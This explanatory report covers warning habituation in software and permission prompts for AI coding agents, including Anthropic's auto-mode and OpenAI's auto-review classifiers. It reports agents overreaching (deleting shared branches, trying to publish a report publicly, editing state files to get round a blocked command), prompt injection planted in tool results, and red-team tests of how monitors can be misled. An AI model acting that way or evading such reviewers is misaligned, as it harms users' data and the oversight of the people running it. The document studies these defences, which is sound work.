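Ignoring a warning can also be sensible if most warnings of its kind are false. Suppose 1 warning in 10,000 is real and a real attack would cost the user $500. Ignoring a warning then costs 5 cents on average, so anyone who would lose more than 5 cents' worth of time by turning back is better off continuing. If half the warnings were real, ignoring one would cost $250 on average.

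A new design might regain a habituated user's attention, but someone who doesn't understand the warning needs clearer wording, and someone who has seen too many false alarms needs fewer of them. A log showing that 90% of users clicked "Allow" isn't enough to tell which problem they had.

### Windows User Account Control

Windows Vista introduced User Account Control in 2007. When a program needs administrator privileges, Windows dims the screen and asks the user whether to allow it. With sudo, by contrast, the user makes the request by typing a command.

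Sara Motiee's *Towards supporting users in assessing the risk in privilege elevation* treats such prompts and low-privilege accounts as two practical ways to apply least privilege. In 2010 Motiee, Kirstie Hawkey and Konstantin Beznosov studied how 45 Windows users handled both. All 45 worked in an administrator account, and 91% didn't know the benefits of a low-privilege account or the risks of a powerful one. The researchers judged that 69% did not use User Account Control correctly. Much of the trouble seems to have come from a lack of understanding, which a more eye-catching prompt wouldn't fix.

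In October 2008, Microsoft reported that home users with administrator accounts approved 89% of prompts in the original Vista and 91% after its first major update, and it worried that they were answering out of habit. In one of its laboratory studies, only 13% of participants could say specifically why they had seen a prompt.

The approval rates are weaker evidence of inattention than they look, because many prompts appeared when the user had just chosen to install something and "yes" was the right answer. A study of attention has to include some prompts that people should refuse.

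### Browser warnings in the laboratory

A secure website identifies itself with a certificate, and the browser shows an SSL warning if the certificate fails its checks. An attacker may be intercepting the connection, but the website's owner may also have forgotten to renew the certificate. Felt's *Improving SSL warnings* also lists wrong clocks on users' computers, Wi-Fi login pages and anti-virus software among the causes.

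For *Crying Wolf* (2009), Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues asked 100 people in a laboratory to look up information on their bank's website and in a university library catalogue. SSL warnings interrupted both tasks. Of the participants using Firefox 2 or Internet Explorer 7, 90% continued to the bank's website, compared with 55% of those using Firefox 3, which made it harder to continue.

For the library, where an attacker had much less to steal, the figure for Firefox 3 was 60%. The small difference suggests that Firefox 3's warning worked mostly as an obstacle, stopping people about equally often whether or not the risk was serious. The researchers also tested their own one-page warning, which 45% ignored at the bank and 80% at the library. People who saw this warning seem to have weighed the risk, although each group had only 20 people.

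### Browser warnings in the field

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) measured how people responded to real warnings on their own computers. It used data from Firefox and Chrome users who had agreed to share it, covering about 25.4 million warnings. The table shows the share of warnings that users clicked through.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site that spreads malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
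| Phishing site | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL error | 33.0% | 70.2% |

These rates range from 7% to 70% over roughly the same two months, so how often people ignore warnings must depend on more than human nature. Differences in how often the warnings were false probably explain much of the range. Both browsers took their malware and phishing warnings from a list that was almost always right, whereas an earlier study had found false SSL warnings on 20% of the thousand most popular secure sites.

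The gap between the browsers' SSL click-through rates comes partly from how they counted. Firefox by default remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome asked on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine a user who turns back from one faulty site and visits another nine times. Firefox would record one click-through from two warnings, or 50%, and Chrome nine from ten, or 90%, although the user did the same thing in both. Chrome also completely blocked faulty connections to some important sites, such as PayPal, where people might have been more careful. This blocking could account for up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.

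An extra click apparently did little to deter people, and it rarely changed the minds of those who had already decided to continue. Chrome users bypassed malware and phishing warnings more often than Firefox users did, even though Chrome's warnings took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one.

Some of the data look like habituation. Chrome users clicked through warnings for the most common SSL error 81.8% of the time, compared with 57.4% for expired certificates, a rarer error. They also decided faster on the common error. But people may see that error repeatedly on a site they know is safe, so the pattern could reflect experience rather than inattention.

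The field results look much better than the 2009 laboratory results, partly because browser makers had since improved their warnings. Laboratories also make people less cautious. When other researchers repeated the 2009 experiment, more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to continue, because they felt safe or wanted to finish the task. In a 2007 study of bank logins, 53% of participants ignored an SSL warning, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did.

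In the field study, Akhawe and Felt couldn't tell which SSL warnings were false, so the people they counted as clicking through include some who were right to do so. The Firefox SSL figure is also based on only about 11,000 warnings, all shown to people testing a pre-release version.

Technical skill may not make people more likely to heed warnings. Linux users, who tend to know more about computers, clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users. The pattern reversed for Chrome's malware warnings, so it doesn't hold generally, but a developer still shouldn't assume that a penetration tester will read prompts more carefully than other users.

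### Permission lists on Android

Older versions of Android listed an app's permissions once, just before installation, and the user had to accept them all or cancel. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 users and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones. In both groups, about 17% looked at the permissions. Of the 25 people it watched, 42% didn't know the list existed.

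Even users who read the permission list could easily misunderstand it. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. The permission to make phone calls appeared under the large heading "Services that cost you money", and nearly a third of the people who saw it thought the app could charge their credit card.

Three of the people who no longer looked at permissions said they used to. About 90% of apps showed a permission warning, so users had many chances to tire of them. One woman stopped worrying about apps that requested her location because so many of them did.

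The careful minority could still protect other people by writing reviews. A fifth of the participants the researchers observed could recall canceling an installation because of permissions, and some had learned about permissions from other users' reviews. A review can warn thousands of people about an app, but nobody will have reviewed an AI agent's request to delete a particular folder.

### Watching attention fall

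Brain imaging and eye tracking can measure attention more directly than clicks can. In *From Warning to Wallpaper*, Anderson, Vance and colleagues tested warnings whose appearance kept changing. In a scanner study of 25 people, activity in brain regions related to attention fell less with these warnings than with ordinary ones. A second experiment tracked the mouse movements of 80 people on their own computers and again found less habituation to the changing warnings.

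Vance and colleagues then followed 15 people for five days. Each day they lay in a scanner and looked at security warnings mixed with ordinary software images, while an eye tracker counted how often their gaze settled on a part of each warning. The average fell from 9.1 times on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Attention recovered a little overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline.

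Lying in a scanner is very different from using a phone, so the researchers also ran a three-week field experiment. They set up an app store and told students that it belonged to someone else. Each weekday, the students installed and ranked three apps on their own phones. The store showed a permission warning before each installation, and the researchers told the students to reject any app that requested one of four dangerous permissions, such as deleting their photos.

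At first the students rejected 87% of the dangerous apps. After three weeks, those who always saw the same design rejected 55%, while those who saw changing designs rejected 76%. The 102 students in the analysis saw about 71 warnings each, or fewer than five a day, so prompts don't have to be very frequent to become less effective.

Poor understanding can't easily explain the drop, because the students had passed a quiz on the four permissions and still called them very concerning at the end. The 21-point gap between the two groups is good evidence of habituation, because both groups experienced the same consequences and differed only in what their warnings looked like. The rest of the decline could partly be boredom with a task the students did for course credit and up to $40. They may also have learned, sensibly, to worry less because nothing bad happened when they ignored a warning.

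Habituation can also spread from one message to another. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) describes an online experiment in which people who had got used to a frequent, harmless notification paid less attention to a security warning they had never seen before. The effect was stronger when the two looked alike, and the researchers ruled out simple fatigue. A later article with the same main title (2025) reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging study, and finds that the effect is smaller when the two messages look different or require different responses. People may therefore pay less attention to an approval prompt if it looks like a "Rate this app" box.

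Whether people read a prompt also depends on when it appears. Sophos' *Why people ignore security alerts up to 87% of the time* (2016) describes research in which people mostly ignored alerts that interrupted another task.

### What helps, and for how long

Changing a warning's appearance has the best long-term evidence, but it only slows habituation. In the three-week experiment, students who saw changing designs rejected 87% of dangerous apps at the start and 76% by the end. Nobody knows what the rate would have been after a year. An earlier laboratory study found that people ignored warnings less often in risky situations when the answer buttons moved at random.

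Another remedy is to make people interact with the detail that matters. Cristian Bravo-Lillo and colleagues had online participants answer the same dialog repeatedly, then changed the text in one field to see who noticed. In their 2013 study, only 14% immediately recognized a change after many repetitions. In 2014, they varied the number of repetitions and found that in an ordinary dialog, frequent exposure cut the share who noticed by two-thirds.

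Designs that delayed people before they could dismiss the dialog did better. More exposure weakened some of them, but not the two designs that forced people to interact with the changed text. A similar design would make the user type a database's name before an agent could delete it. Each experiment lasted only one session, so people might still learn to copy the name without thinking.

In 2015 Android began asking for sensitive permissions when an app first needed them, instead of listing them all before installation. A request for the camera makes more sense just after the user has pressed a camera button. Users could also refuse one permission and keep the app, which the old list didn't allow. Bram Bonné and colleagues studied 157 people for six weeks and reported in 2017 that participants granted 84% of these requests. But the study had no group using the old design, so it can't show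 how much the timing helped.

Asking users to approve every use of a protected resource would be impossible. Primal Wijesekera and colleagues recorded what apps did on 36 people's phones for a week and counted about 100,000 such uses per phone per day. Android therefore usually remembered the user's first answer and applied it to later uses, even when the situation had changed. The participants would have liked to block over a third of the uses they were asked about, often because the app was doing something they didn't expect at that moment.

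Google redesigned Chrome's SSL warning after the 2013 study. The new version had a prominent button for returning to safety and hid the option to continue behind another link. In a field experiment, the share of users who turned back rose by nearly 30 percentage points, although users understood the danger little better than before. This design works well when nearly everyone should make the same choice. It would work poorly for an approval prompt that users should usually accept, because they would quickly learn where the hidden link was.

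Software can also ask less often by remembering users' answers. Chrome began remembering users' decisions about SSL warnings for a week after its engineers compared six storage periods in a field experiment. A longer period means fewer repeated prompts, but a mistaken decision also stays in effect longer.

Windows 7 reduced its prompts by automatically granting administrator powers to many of Microsoft's own components. Security researchers soon showed that malware could use those components to get the same powers without a prompt. A better approach is to remove the need for these powers, for example by having a program save its settings in the user's own folder instead of a protected one.

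### Approving a stranger's login

Many companies send a prompt to an employee's phone after someone enters the right password. An attacker who has stolen the password can keep trying to log in, triggering a new prompt each time, until the employee taps "Approve" by mistake or to make the prompts stop. Security staff call this a multi-factor authentication (MFA) fatigue attack.

In September 2022, an attacker who had a contractor's password got into Uber's systems by repeatedly trying to log in. According to Uber, the contractor at first refused the requests to approve the login but eventually accepted one. The earlier refusals didn't protect Uber because the attacker needed only one approval.

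Attackers don't always need to persist. Microsoft reported the same year that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try. If an attacker has the passwords of 69 employees and each employee has an independent 1% chance of accepting, the chance that at least one accepts is about 50%.

With number matching, the login screen displays a number and the employee has to type it into the phone app. An employee who didn't start the login can't see the attacker's screen, so an absent-minded tap no longer approves the login. A random guess at a two-digit number would succeed about once in a hundred tries. In October 2022, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recommended number matching to organizations that couldn't yet adopt phishing-resistant sign-in. Microsoft began requiring it for push notifications in its Authenticator app in May 2023.

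The case for number matching rests mainly on how it works, since there seems to be no public trial comparing account takeovers with and without it. It should be very effective against accidental approvals, but an attacker can still phone the employee, pretend to be technical support and read out the number. A fake login page can also show the employee the number from the real one. This is why CISA regards it as a stopgap and prefers hardware keys, which check the website's address themselves.

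Number matching makes people pay attention, and it also ties the approval to a login on a screen the user can see. This makes a prompt the user didn't trigger hard to approve, even for someone who isn't thinking.

### Starting the request yourself

Elevation can work in a similar way. When the penetration tester turns on her extra powers before writing an exploit, she already knows what she wants to do and doesn't have to notice a signal. If a planted instruction leads an agent to try something dangerous while the powers are off, the attempt fails. If the system showed an approval prompt instead, she might click "Allow".

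Franziska Roesner and colleagues proposed building phone permissions on the same principle, in a design they called user-driven access control. Pressing a camera button controlled by the operating system would both take the picture and give the app permission to take it, so the user wouldn't need a separate prompt.

None of the studies above, and apparently no other published study, directly compares a rare step that the user starts with a frequent prompt that the software starts. The evidence that rarity helps is fairly good, since attention falls with repetition and partly recovers after a rest. The evidence that it matters who starts the request is mostly indirect. A fair test would give two groups the same tasks and the same number of decisions, with one group switching powers on and the other answering prompts, and count how many of a few planted harmful actions each group let through.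 If one group made fewer decisions, the researchers couldn't separate the effect of rarity from the effect of who starts the request.

Steps that users start themselves can become automatic too. Vance and colleagues distinguish habituation, a loss of attention to a signal, from habit, a learned action that a cue triggers. Someone who types "sudo" before every command has no prompt to ignore but may have stopped thinking about the command.

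Attackers can also persuade people to start the harmful step themselves. In the ClickFix attacks that spread from 2024, attackers used fake error pages to trick visitors into copying a command and running it on their own computers. The victims believed they were fixing a problem.

A rarely used switch also has to cover more actions than a prompt does. If the tester turns her powers on for an hour and her agent takes 50 risky actions, she makes one careful decision instead of 50 hurried ones, but she may never look at most of the actions. The switch therefore needs narrow limits on what the agent can reach and how long the powers last, because otherwise an agent that goes wrong in the first minute can do damage for the rest of the hour.

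## What happens when an AI agent asks its user for permission?

Coding agents ask for permission much more often than Windows or a web browser does. An agent fixing a bug in a company's web shop may need to edit five files, install a package, run the tests and upload the result. In the strictest setting, it stops to ask before most of these steps. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), such prompts leave developers with dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, while the students in the app-store experiment grew careless with fewer than five.

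### From approving everything to checking nothing

According to Anthropic, Claude Code in Manual mode asks for permission before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. To reduce these prompts, users can write allow-rules, which approve a type of command in advance. A narrow rule might cover only the command that runs a project's tests. A rule for every command that begins with "python" is far riskier, because a Python program can do almost anything on the computer, including delete files.

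A sandbox limits what the agent can reach, much as capability tokens do. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox in which the operating system confines the agent's commands to chosen folders and network addresses, and the agent can work within those limits without asking. Both limits are necessary because an agent with open network access could send the programmer's login keys to a stranger, and an agent that could change any file could break out of the sandbox and reach the network. Anthropic notes that the sandbox built into Claude Code restricts only shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), so the agent's file-editing tools and add-ons still run directly on the computer.

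Users can also turn off nearly all the checks through bypass mode in Claude Code or Full Access in OpenAI's Codex. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns against skipping permissions outside isolated environments.

In spring 2026 both companies introduced a middle option, in which a second model reviews the agent's requests in place of the user. Anthropic calls this auto mode, and OpenAI calls it auto-review. Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August, and by November interactive terminal sessions on every plan started in it.

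### What the approval rates show

Claude Code's users approve nearly every permission prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported an approval rate of 93% in March 2026, and by August it was 97%. Anthropic says such a high rate suggests that many users are clicking by reflex.

As with the Windows prompts, though, "yes" may usually be the right answer. If 1 command in 100 is dangerous, someone who never makes a mistake will approve 99% of them. OpenAI's automatic reviewer also approves around 99% of the requests it checks, and boredom can't explain that. The rise since March could mean that the agent now proposes fewer bad commands.

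When Claude presents a plan, however, users reject it 39% of the time, so many evidently read the plans and object to them. But people can reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, and a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command, so the rejections don't show that users would spot a dangerous step.

Users' settings are better evidence that they want fewer prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands. Anthropic says 5% allowed every command and another 43% had rules like the one for Python, which in practice allow almost as much. It doesn't say whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with rules, so the share of users with very broad rules could be either about 24% or about 48%. 62% of users had tried bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and a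 quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) connects these habits to real damage. It examines 290 reports of agents misusing files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not how it would affect the files. A prompt for "python3 setup.py" looks routine, for example, but approving it runs whatever code that file contains. The reports can't show how often such habits lead to damage, because they leave out sessions in which nothing went wrong.

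### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic tested attention more directly in an experiment it published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, which took place in an environment Anthropic had set up for it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. If the tester approved it, nothing dangerous ran.

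Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%). The published totals also show how far the refusals and blocks overlapped.

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If these testers had reviewed everything that auto mode let through, they would have stopped only six more commands.

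The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The decline fits earlier research on habituation. But they approved about 83% even early on, so fatigue during the session can't explain most of the failures. Some testers may not have understood the command, and others may already have had a habit of clicking "yes" from previous work.

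The experiment may make programmers look more careless than they are with their own projects. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and people in the laboratory studies of browser warnings took more risks because they felt safe. Each tester also saw only one planted command, so nobody knows whether those who refused it would have caught the next one. Another concern is that Anthropic sells the product that performed better. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval, but notes that it still missed 11% of the commands and asks for more independent confirmation.

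Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. As graded by a model, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This agrees with the experiment, but Anthropic didn't assign the modes at random, and some users may have chosen manual approval because their work was risky.

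### What other researchers found

Developers say they pay more attention to some prompts than to others. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% approved by default, and 33.6% had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra powers. If they do, users could approve 97% of requests and still carefully review the few that matter. The results from Anthropic's testers give little reason to think so, although the testers weren't protecting their own files.

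*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were about as likely to do this (61%) as the others (67%). Reviewing the code doesn't replace reviewing the actions, because a command that reads a password file or deletes data may leave no trace in the code.

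Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Among those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't aware of one. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Both surveys rely on self-reports, so the true rates of careless approval are probably higher.

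*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a study in which 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. One group reviewed every action. Another reviewed only the ten that a model had flagged, which included all seven that overreached. A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

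| Group | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Saw what a model picked out | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Wrote rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People who approved every action did much better here than Anthropic's testers, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. The session was short, and the prompts described each action in plain language instead of showing a command. Some approvals weren't mistakes. Most people were happy for the agent to call the airport and confirm the flight, which Yan counted as overreach because nobody had asked for it.

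Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 didn't make people more careful, at least over a short session. The model picked out every overreaching action, and people then approved 46% of them. The rules did worst because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel protected. Yan added people to the rules group after random assignment ended, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable.

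### How auto mode reviews an action

Claude Code sends only some of the agent's actions to the classifier. It lets the agent read files and edit most files in the current project without review, because the programmer can check and undo those edits later. Narrow allow-rules still apply, but auto mode sets aside the broad ones, such as the rule for Python. The classifier reviews most of what remains, including shell commands and requests to websites.

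It works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no on whether to allow the action, and leans towards blocking. If the answer is no, a second stage reasons through the same material before deciding. If the action is still blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

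In an incident from Anthropic's records that closely resembles the earlier branch token example, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Anthropic designed auto mode to block such a command because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible.

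The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because an agent trying to delete something could write that the user had implicitly approved it, and the classifier might then allow the deletion. Anthropic also removes the results of tool calls, since attackers plant instructions there. If a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside address "for validation", the classifier never receives the file, but it can still block the agent because the user never asked the agent to send passwords anywhere. A separate check scans files and web pages for planted instructions and warns the agent about them.

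Anthropic tested other combinations of inputs. When the classifier also received the explanations and results, it did worse on real cases of overreach. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested. With the combination Anthropic chose, the classifier can't tell, for example, whether an agent that cancels "job abc123" looked up that ID or invented it.

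### Why the error rates differ

In Anthropic's March tests, auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for its employees. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. Auto mode's first stage alone would have missed 6.6% of those but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions. Anthropic accepted more misses to get far fewer interruptions.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (tidy a proposed change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

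Apollo Research, an outside company, tested the system on harder material in a pilot described in *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026). It inserted attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the project, such as whether its code was public. When Apollo retested the classifier, partly on attacks Anthropic had never received, the overall miss rate had fallen from 12% to 7%.

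*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests written so that the user's aim was clear but the exact target or the risk level was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far. More than a third of all actions that changed something never reached the classifier, because the agent made them by editing project files. When the usual cleanup command was unavailable, agents often got the same effect by editing the files that record the system's state.

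| Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| Real overreach at Anthropic | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Planted commands in the tester experiment | 11% |
| Apollo Research's attacks | 12%, then 7% |
| Ji and colleagues' ambiguous requests | 81% |

The fall from 12% to 7% doesn't mean that the 17% miss rate for real actions has also fallen. Apollo's attacks imitate a hostile agent, while the 52 real actions came from agents that were trying to help. An attack with a stranger's address in the command may be easier to spot than an overeager deletion, which looks like ordinary work. The 17% is also uncertain because it represents only nine of 52 actions, and the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

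The 81% comes from requests that Ji and colleagues made ambiguous on purpose, so it doesn't describe typical work, though people do make requests like "clean up old branches." Anthropic has changed the classifier since the April test. But according to its November documentation, agents can still edit most project files without review, so that gap probably remains.

The risk to users depends on both the miss rate and how often agents try something dangerous. If an agent overreaches once in 10,000 actions and auto mode misses 17% of these, about one in every 59,000 actions is an overreach that gets through.

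Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test resistance to prompt injection. None of the 720 attempts against Anthropic's newest models succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded in bypass mode, so most of the protection came from the models themselves. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop attacks in which a project's instructions tell the agent to download a helper program that secretly steals data.

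### OpenAI's auto-review

Codex normally runs in a sandbox and needs approval only for actions that go outside it. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the sandbox's limits stay the same when a separate agent takes over the approvals. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from internal use, of which 9,280 stay inside the sandbox. The reviewer approves 713 of the remaining 720 and refuses seven. Codex finds a safer way in four of those seven cases, so a person has to decide on three actions instead of 720.

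In artificial tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of overreaching actions and 99.3% of prompt injection attacks of three kinds. The rate for prompt injection drops to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, although OpenAI's researchers often agreed that the cases it missed weren't serious. OpenAI wrote its own test cases, so these percentages can't be used to judge whether auto-review is better than auto mode. Trajectory Labs tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems on the same attacks. Of these, 19.03% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Full Access and 5.83% with auto-review, but Anthropic paid for the test and OpenAI updated auto-review shortly before the results came out.

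Trębacz and colleagues say that OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead the reviewer. They also don't claim that it protects against a model that hides its intentions, which could make a harmful request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox. Anthropic similarly concedes that any classifier will miss something, so it also limits what an agent can reach.

### Which decisions should still reach a person?

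The classifier's typical mistake suggests that an agent should ask the user when a request is unclear. The classifier usually identifies deleting branches as dangerous, but it can't reliably determine which branches the programmer meant, and she can answer that in a few seconds. Developers seem to want such questions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% wanted the agent to stop when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted it to stop before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In Claude Code, users can write an "ask" rule that forces a prompt for particular commands even in auto mode.

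An agent has no reason to ask for permission that its user would always refuse. Of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues, 56.1% would never give an agent full administrator powers, and 61.7% would never give it sensitive data. A rule that blocks these requests would be safer for them than a prompt they might approve by accident. A rule is also more reliable than telling the agent "don't push" (don't upload the changes). Claude Code's classifier enforces such an instruction, but it can lose the instruction when Claude Code shortens a long conversation.

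The prompts that remain should describe effects instead of commands. A programmer can judge "Delete 14 branches from the shared server, including 3 with unfinished work", but may not be able to judge a line of code full of symbols. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of code changes were less likely to approve requests to read secrets or run destructive commands, though this doesn't prove that the comparisons made them careful.

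Plans have these advantages, and they let the user make one decision before the work starts instead of dozens in the middle of it. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes down what it intends to do, and it normally can't edit the code until the user agrees. Rejecting a plan can also rule out a whole approach. Salerno and colleagues argue that permission systems should distinguish rejecting an approach from refusing a single action, since an agent that can't run one command may try another way to do the same thing.

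The 39% rejection rate makes plan review promising, but there seems to be no published test of whether people notice a dangerous step in a plan. Users could miss one in a long plan, just as they do in a long session. The agent also writes the plan before it knows what will go wrong. In one case at Anthropic, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive and, when that failed, tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. A plan would have mentioned only the internal drive, so even a user who read it all would have needed a check on the later action.

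## Who is left out of the higher tiers, and who decides?

Applicants can't overrule Anthropic or OpenAI when the company turns them down for a higher tier, whereas a programmer can often approve an action that auto mode has blocked. A few private firms therefore have a large say in which defenders get to use the strongest security models.

### Why give some people access first?

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) set out the theory behind these programmes before ChatGPT existed. A developer that publishes a model loses control of it, because users can retrain it, copy it and pass it on. If the model stays on the developer's servers, people can use it without getting what they need to rebuild it. The developer can then vet users, give them different levels of access, watch for abuse, and withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous.

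Shevlane thought that releasing only part of a technology rarely works, because people either know too little to use it or enough to misuse it. For example, Microsoft researchers published a chatbot without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its answers were often offensive. Anyone determined enough could find a substitute for the missing code online.

Differential access also aims to put defenders ahead of attackers. Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon helped coin the term in a 2025 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* describes it as promoting access for defenders while limiting access to the most dangerous abilities. One of the report's sample schemes would let many independent researchers generate exploits under monitoring. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic now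 lets individuals apply for that kind of access.

In April 2026, OpenAI promised "clear, objective criteria" in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) and rejected the idea that a company should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. At the time, Anthropic was giving its strongest model only to a small group.

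The two companies' access policies have since become more similar. Anthropic now lets individuals apply for a tier that includes Mythos models, while OpenAI has closed Red to new individual applicants. OpenAI promised objectivity, but its published criteria are vaguer than Anthropic's.

### Who can't get in

If the penetration tester leaves her firm to work for herself, she can get only the lowest tier at either company as an individual, although her skills haven't changed. She could register a business, but Anthropic's route for smaller testing firms requires at least two certified testers, so she can't use it while she works alone.

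A testing firm can also qualify if it has recently been credited publicly, in its own name, with finding a flaw. This rule most helps people who are already good at finding flaws without the restricted model.

The OSCP, one of the certificates Anthropic names, costs well over $1,000 with its course, which is a few days' pay for some testers and months' pay for others. A university can apply to the programme, but Anthropic's instructions for Red Team Access describe company red teams, testing firms and government red teams, and a professor who studies attacks doesn't clearly belong to any of these groups.

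OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and it can't approve someone defending a hospital where the programme is unavailable, however strong their evidence. Employees whose company hasn't applied need a separate account to apply as individuals, because individual applicants must turn on a stricter sign-in mode that employer-managed accounts can't use. OpenAI also says that a contract or purchase can't guarantee access.

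Nobody outside the companies can tell how many people these rules exclude. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have published its number of applications, its approval rate or the countries its members come from. In April OpenAI planned to reach thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, but that doesn't show how many it approved.

Project Glasswing is slightly better documented. IAPS's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* counts 12 major technology firms among the project's launch partners and says that federal agencies and critical infrastructure seemed less involved. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, write that the first group was mostly large US firms. Such firms make software that much of the world uses, so their early access helps many other people.

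Many other defenders could get access but couldn't do much with it. A small hospital may have nobody who can check a model's findings, test a patch and install it without interrupting treatment. Ee and Kraprayoon argue that such organizations need staff and money as well as a model, and want governments to pay for engineers to work inside them. One US programme is already spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws in hospital systems.

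OpenAI has also proposed reaching smaller defenders through security companies, industry bodies and government-backed programmes, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders*. This would probably help the hospital more than a place in a higher tier. It would not help the freelance tester, who knows how to use the model but can't get access to it. Jaya Baloo, an executive at the security company Aisle, argues in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* that restrictions can widen the gap between well-resourced organizations and everyone else.

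### Rejection and withdrawal

OpenAI no longer bans all second attempts, but its support staff still can't overrule a rejection or give details about the checks behind it.

This makes it hard to tell a judgement from a mistake. In a forum thread from August, *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, one applicant asked whether OpenAI had compared its record of a failed check with the result held by Persona, an identity verification company. By the applicant's account, support staff repeatedly replied that they couldn't override results, disclose reasons or offer an appeal, none of which the applicant had asked for. OpenAI hasn't confirmed the story, but a company needs some way to find out when it has made a clerical error.

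OpenAI has a good reason to keep some details secret, since a criminal who learns which fraud check caught him can prepare for it next time. That doesn't justify hiding every reason for a rejection, because telling an applicant that a passport photo was blurred, or that the programme doesn't cover their country, would reveal very little.

Appeals could also let in more malicious applicants, but the earlier example of a million applicants suggests that a developer can offer careful appeals despite that risk. If the checks pass 2% of the malicious applicants, the developer rejects 980 of them and 99,900 honest people, so about 99% of the people it rejects are honest. If they all appealed and human reviewers accepted half of the honest appeals, 49,950 honest people would gain access.

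| Malicious appeals that succeed | Malicious share of all approved users | Below the 1 in 10,000 threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 13,800 | Yes |
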